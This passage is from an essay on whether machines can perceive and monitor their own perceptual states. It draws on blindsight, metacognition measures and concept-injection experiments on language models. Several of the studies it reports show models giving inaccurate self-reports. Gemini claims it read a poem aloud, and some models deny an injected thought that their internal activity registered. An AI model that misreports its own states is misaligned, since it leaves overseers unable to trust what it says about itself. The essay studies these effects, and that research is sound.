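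Researchers can also wrongly count people as unaware if they test everyone's awareness and keep only those who score at chance, a practice that *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (2026) warns against. Someone who can detect a picture 55 per cent of the time will still score 50 or less out of 100 about 18 per cent of the time. But *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* (2026) notes that many experiments have found no effect of hidden stimuli, and suggests that some may have been so strict that they hid the stimuli too well. In *Better methods won't achieve consensus*, Phillips argues that improved experiments will not end the dispute while researchers disagree about how sensitivity and bias relate to consciousness.

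### What each result would mean for a machine

If Block is right, a person can perceive something without experiencing it. Searle's theory of seeing makes experience part of what a visual state is about, so it would not cover all perception. Higher-order theories already allow for unconscious perceptions. Someone who denies that the robot sees the dog would need a reason besides its lack of experience, but the robot would still have to meet the other conditions for perceiving, such as having perceptual constancies.

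If Phillips is right, nobody has yet shown that people perceive anything without experiencing it. This could be because experience is part of perceiving, in which case a machine without experience cannot perceive. But the two might go together in people only because of how human brains work, and a machine that works differently might then perceive without experience.

*Unconscious perception reconsidered* (Phillips 2018) also offers a bolder hypothesis: whatever meets the conditions for perception by an individual is thereby conscious of what it perceives. If that holds for machines, a robot that met Burge's conditions would experience the dog as well as see it. Anyone sure that the robot had no experience would have to conclude that it failed one of the conditions.

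Even an undisputed case of blindsight would not show that something with no experience at all can perceive. GY is awake, sees normally to his left, understands the instructions and consciously decides what to guess. He uses the signal in making that decision, which is one reason for saying that he, and not just his brain, detects the movement. A robot without experience makes no conscious decisions, so one could accept that GY perceives unconsciously and still think that only a conscious being can do so. A follower of Burge could reply that the signal belongs to GY because it guides what he does, and that a camera's signal can guide a robot in the same way. Experiments on people cannot settle this, because researchers have no way to remove all of someone's experience and leave her able to take part. Deep anaesthesia presumably removes all experience, but it also stops the patient from responding.

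## Can a machine monitor its own perceptual states?

When the guard thinks "I can see the dog, but only just", she is judging her own seeing as well as the yard. The warehouse program could easily print the same sentence. For the sentence to show that the program had observed its own perceiving, four things would have to be true:

1. The report is accurate. The dog really does register only weakly in the network.
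2. The state that the program reports causes the report. A program that printed "only just" whenever the forecast mentioned fog would often be right, but it would print the same words if the dog stood right under the lamp.
3. The cause does not run through the program's own output. If the program printed "dog, fox, dog, cat" and then concluded from its log that it was unsure, anyone with the log could have concluded the same.
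4. The program represents the state as its own. It registers that its own view of the dog is poor, not just that the yard is foggy.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets similar conditions for introspection in the models of Anthropic, where he works. He replaces the ownership condition with a requirement that the model has represented its state before putting it into words. Suppose researchers stimulate a model in a way that drives it to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the stimulation. The answer is accurate, but the model recognised nothing about its state before saying the word.

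### Why a confidence score is not enough

The classifier gave the picture of the dog a probability of 0.94. This score is accurate if 94 of every 100 pictures with the same score show dogs. The network's activity causes the score, and the program does not need to read its log to get it.

But the network computes 0.94 whether or not anything uses it. The number would still appear in the chip if an engineer disconnected the gate, the screen and the log. It also gives only the probability that the picture shows a dog rather than a cat or a fox. It doesn't measure whether the network is in a good position to tell, so the network may still compute 0.94 when frost covers half the lens.

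Using the score does not show that a program monitors its own perceptual states. If the program passes every picture with a top score below 0.8 to the guard, it seems to know when it is uncertain. The psychologist Robert Hampton found similar behavior in rhesus monkeys in 2001. He let them decline a memory test and take a smaller reward instead, and they did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. Carruthers objected to this kind of evidence because a weak memory could make a monkey less inclined to take the test without the monkey representing its memory as weak. The same objection applies to the program, since a low score could make it pass a picture to the guard without the program representing its classification as uncertain.

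### Measuring confidence in people

Psychologists measure how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy. Suppose two guards each watch 100 short clips and say whether a dog or a fox went past, and both are right 80 times. Anna is sure of 60 of her right answers and 5 of her mistakes. She is right 92 per cent of the time when she is sure and 57 per cent of the time when she isn't. Ben is sure of 72 of his right answers and 18 of his mistakes. He is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not he is sure, so his confidence doesn't track his accuracy.

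Comparing how well people judge their own accuracy is harder when one of them sees better, because confidence usually tracks accuracy more closely on easy tasks. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced meta-d′ in 2012 to deal with this. Meta-d′ is the sensitivity (d′) that an ideal observer would need to produce a person's confidence ratings. Someone with a d′ of 1.7 and a meta-d′ of 1.2 has a ratio of about 0.7, so her confidence reflects only part of the evidence behind her choices.

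Even a ratio of 1 would not show that she monitors her own perceiving. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that confidence can track accuracy because it comes from the same evidence as the choice, as the classifier's score does. In 2017 Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw compared that explanation with one in which the brain has separate information about how it made the choice. Separate information would explain why people who press the wrong button often know at once that they made a mistake. The dog classifier cannot catch its mistakes this way because it always picks the category with the highest score, so it can never answer "dog" while its scores favour "fox".

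### Telling the world from imagination

Lau thinks the brain also monitors whether a signal comes from the world. Activity in the visual cortex can come from light, imagination or random firing, and Lau proposes that a further mechanism, probably in the prefrontal cortex, distinguishes between these sources. If the mechanism classifies the activity as caused by something outside, the person consciously sees that thing. If it classifies a useful signal as noise, the result may be blindsight. The mechanism works automatically and needs no concept of seeing, so an animal or a machine could meet Lau's requirement more easily than Rosenthal's.

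People sometimes fail at what psychologists call reality monitoring, the ability to tell perceived things from imagined ones. In 1910 Cheves Perky asked people to imagine objects such as a banana on a screen while she secretly projected faint pictures there. They mistook the pictures for their own mental images. In 2023 Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming reported the opposite mistake. People who vividly imagined a striped pattern were more likely to say that a real one had appeared. Dijkstra and Fleming suggested that the brain treats a signal as real if it is strong enough.

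### A model that guesses its own temperature

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) require less than the four conditions. They count a model's report about itself as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report.

Comșa and Shanahan first asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its reply included the claim that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. They conclude that it was imitating the way human writers talk about their work.

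Comșa and Shanahan then asked Gemini about its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. The program divides every score by the temperature T before applying the softmax formula. With the dog classifier's scores of 4, 1 and 0, the top probability is 0.94 at T = 1, 0.74 at T = 2 and over 0.99 at T = 0.5. At a temperature of 0.5, Gemini correctly estimated that the setting was low, because its answers had been consistent and focused. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection, since the temperature affected the text, which led to the report. They presume that no conscious experience accompanied it.

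Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare this to taking a sleeping man's temperature and showing him the thermometer when he wakes. He can say correctly that he has a fever, but nobody would call that introspection. They also found that four models from OpenAI and Google nearly always reported a high sampling temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. A model was no better at judging its own temperature than at judging another model's.

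Comșa and Shanahan can reply that people may learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's. That may be true of motives, but the guard can tell that she barely sees the dog without listening to herself describe it.

Song and colleagues propose that a system introspects only if its method is more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. This rules out the thermometer, but it also means that a machine could stop introspecting because somebody invented an equally reliable way to read its chips with less computation. The requirement that the report not depend on the machine's output avoids this odd result.

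Zakharova (2025) objects in *Missing the Subject* that lightweight accounts of introspection are too permissive, because they also cover the ordinary self-regulation found in many complex systems. For example, a furnace that shuts itself down when it overheats responds to its own state, but it does not represent that state as its own.

### Planting a thought

It is hard to check what a model says about its internal states, because nobody knows independently what those states are. Lindsey addressed this problem by inserting a known concept into those states, in experiments that Anthropic first published in October 2025.

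As a language model processes a word, each layer reads a long list of numbers, h, and adds to it. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded these numbers just before the model answered the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted their average for other words. The difference is a vector, v. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind, asked whether it noticed one, and replaced h at one layer with

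h + αv

where α is the strength of the injection. A trial counted as a success only if the answer made sense, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and named the right concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, so these rates may not hold for the models of late 2026.

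Lindsey also tested whether a model keeps such thoughts apart from what it reads. He injected a concept while the model was processing an unrelated sentence. All the models could often name the concept when asked what word they were thinking about and still copy the sentence exactly.

Lindsey tested whether a model could recognize that an answer was not its own. He asked for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, filled in an irrelevant word such as "bread" as the model's answer, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the answer, it more often answered that the word was intended, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the concept after the answer did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activity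 to judge whether an answer was its own, so altering that activity can easily mislead it.

Lindsey says none of this directly shows that the model represents its own state. His indirect argument is that a planted concept of bread might make a model say "bread", but saying "yes, I notice something" requires a further step.

### What the models detect

Other research suggests that this further step may need very little. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that injecting a concept made it more likely to answer yes to any question. The model did better on questions where a bias towards yes could not help. When they injected a concept into one of ten sentences, it picked the right sentence up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance, but only for injections in early layers.

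Larger models can detect an injected concept without identifying it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection on between 4 and 54 per cent of coherent trials, but it named the right concept on at most 14 per cent. It reported none in 30 trials without an injection. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". When the injection stopped before the answer began, the model reported injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and identifies the concept, if at all, through the injection's continuing effect on its words.

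They compare this to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's finding that people often explain their own behaviour confidently but wrongly. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers tended to choose the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings, then said they had chosen it for its quality. But the guard who can barely see the dog usually knows both that it is a dog and that she can barely see it. She could not learn this from a monitor that detects only that something is wrong.

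Under injection, Qwen also answered yes to some absurd questions. At one setting, it answered yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. At many layers it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself, which counts against the idea that it represents the state as its own. Lederman and Mahowald did find layers where it reported its own injections more often than another model's, so a general tendency to answer yes does not fully explain its reports.

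Singh and colleagues changed the experiment to test whether models detect injections specifically. On some trials they injected nothing, but began the prompt by telling the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had seemed to notice injections, often reported an injection on these trials too. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models still could not tell the two kinds of trial apart.

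This does not prove that the models monitor nothing. Someone can notice that she feels uneasy without knowing whether the cause is coffee or a noise outside, and Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without identifying their causes. But they also point out that a very simple program could pass the original test by printing "my activations were altered" whenever its numbers got too large. The report would be accurate, caused by the state it describes, and independent of earlier output, yet the program need not represent anything about itself.

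They found a different problem with experiments in which a model learns from examples to predict labels that researchers have calculated from the model's activity. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did as well as the model. When the labels were unrelated to the words' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the most common answer.

Studying the circuits inside a model gives better evidence than its answers alone. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a circuit in Google's Gemma 3 27B that responds to injected vectors representing concepts. Soon after an injection, some of the model's features (patterns of activity) respond to the vector and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Different concepts activate different early features, but these act on many of the same later ones.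 The model uses largely separate mechanisms to name the concept. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, the ability to tell the difference appeared when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

This is more than the model repeating a planted word, but it is still unclear whether the circuit represents "my state is unusual" or only "something is unusual". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies Lindsey's conditions to another task and also offers only indirect evidence that the model represents its own state. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) adds that the usual comparison with a random vector of equal size is imperfect, because two injections of the same size can disrupt the model's processing to different degrees.

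A model can also detect an injection but deny it in its answers, so a denial is weak evidence that nothing in the model registered the injection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes models that denied an earlier injection even though their internal probabilities for "yes" and "no" carried information about it. In Gemma, removing a pattern connected with refusing requests raised detection from 11 to 64 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7 per cent.

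### Did the model see it or think it?

Most of these experiments used only text. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested reality monitoring in six models that also accept pictures. They showed each model a picture, sometimes injected a concept, and asked it to name the main object it saw, say whether there was an injected thought, and name the thought.

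When shown a plain grey picture, Gemma 3 27B named the injected concept as a thought, without claiming to see it, on 35 per cent of trials. When the researchers made the same injection but asked only for the first word that came to mind, the model gave the concept on 3 per cent of trials. It reported an injection in 3 of 972 trials without one. None of the other models showed a comparable ability. InternVL3.5-8B reported an injected thought for 150 of 151 pictures when nothing had been injected, and often named something associated with the picture, such as "happy" for a dog.

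Gemma was much worse at distinguishing thoughts from pictures when the picture contained an unrelated object, with its success rate falling from 35 to 3 per cent. Stronger injections also made it more likely to report the concept as something it saw, which it did on none of the trials at the weakest setting and on 51 per cent at a setting four times as strong. This resembles Dijkstra and Fleming's finding that people mistake strong imagery for something real, though it does not show that Gemma and people make the mistake for the same reason.

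When the researchers instead injected a concept into the part of the model's activity that carries the picture, Gemma reported seeing the absent object on nearly half of trials at one layer and almost never reported an injection. Random disturbances at the same positions led it to report injections on up to 46 per cent of trials. So it could notice that something was wrong with its visual activity, but not when the activity looked like a normal sign of an object. Concept injections of this kind also put the absent object into 87 per cent of captions when the researchers asked Gemma to caption real photographs and didn't mention thoughts.

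Gemma cannot fairly be expected to notice a perfect forgery. If someone made the guard's visual cortex behave exactly as it does when a dog is there, she would presumably say she saw a dog. But Gemma's failures with a visible object are harder to excuse, because in those cases the researchers did not alter the activity that carried the picture. Gemma's answers also depended too much on the wording of the question. Asking about injected thoughts before asking what it saw cut its success rate to zero. Adding a vector that favoured "yes" at a later layer raised the rate to 39 per cent, so the information was still there.

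### Tools that put a model's activity into words

Engineers can also learn about a model's states without prompting it to report them, by training an explainer model to describe the other model's internal activity in ordinary language. If such a tool worked on the warehouse network, the guard might read "weak signs of a dog, possibly a fox". This description could be accurate, and the network's state would cause it, but the network would not be observing its own state, just as a patient does not observe her brain when a doctor reads her scan. The observer would again be outside the network, as in the original argument about the word "dog".

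Tools that describe another model's activity may also do less than they seem to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that such a tool can pass standard tests without any access to that activity, so a fluent description is not enough to show that the tool has read it.

Engineers could feed the description back into the model it describes. The model could then use the description to be more careful, much as the man with the thermometer could take an aspirin. The model would have learned about its state from an instrument, and it would represent that state as its own only if it also registered that the description was about itself.

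### Who would count a success

Suppose a patrol robot met all four conditions reliably. When it could barely see the dog, it would register this, drive closer and look again. It would also not confuse a dirty lens with a fault in its network.

Anyone who accepts Armstrong's theory of inner sense should say that the robot observes its own observations if its visual states are perceptions. Bach would go further and call this consciousness. Rosenthal would ask whether the robot really had the thought that it was seeing a dog, and would care less about how the thought arose, as long as it did not come from conscious inference. Lau would care more about whether the robot automatically distinguished signals from the world from signals it had generated itself than about whether it could report on them.

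Brentano would not accept a separate monitor, however accurate, because he thought awareness of seeing is part of the seeing. Dretske could accept that the robot had found out that it sees, but would deny that this made its seeing conscious. Searle and Lerchner would say that the monitor only adds more states that have no meaning of their own.

For Burge, whether the robot can observe its own observations depends on the states it monitors. If they represent the dog accurately or inaccurately and belong to the robot as a whole, the robot perceives the dog and can also track how well it does so. If they only register light, even a perfect monitor would track only registrations, because the robot would have no observations.
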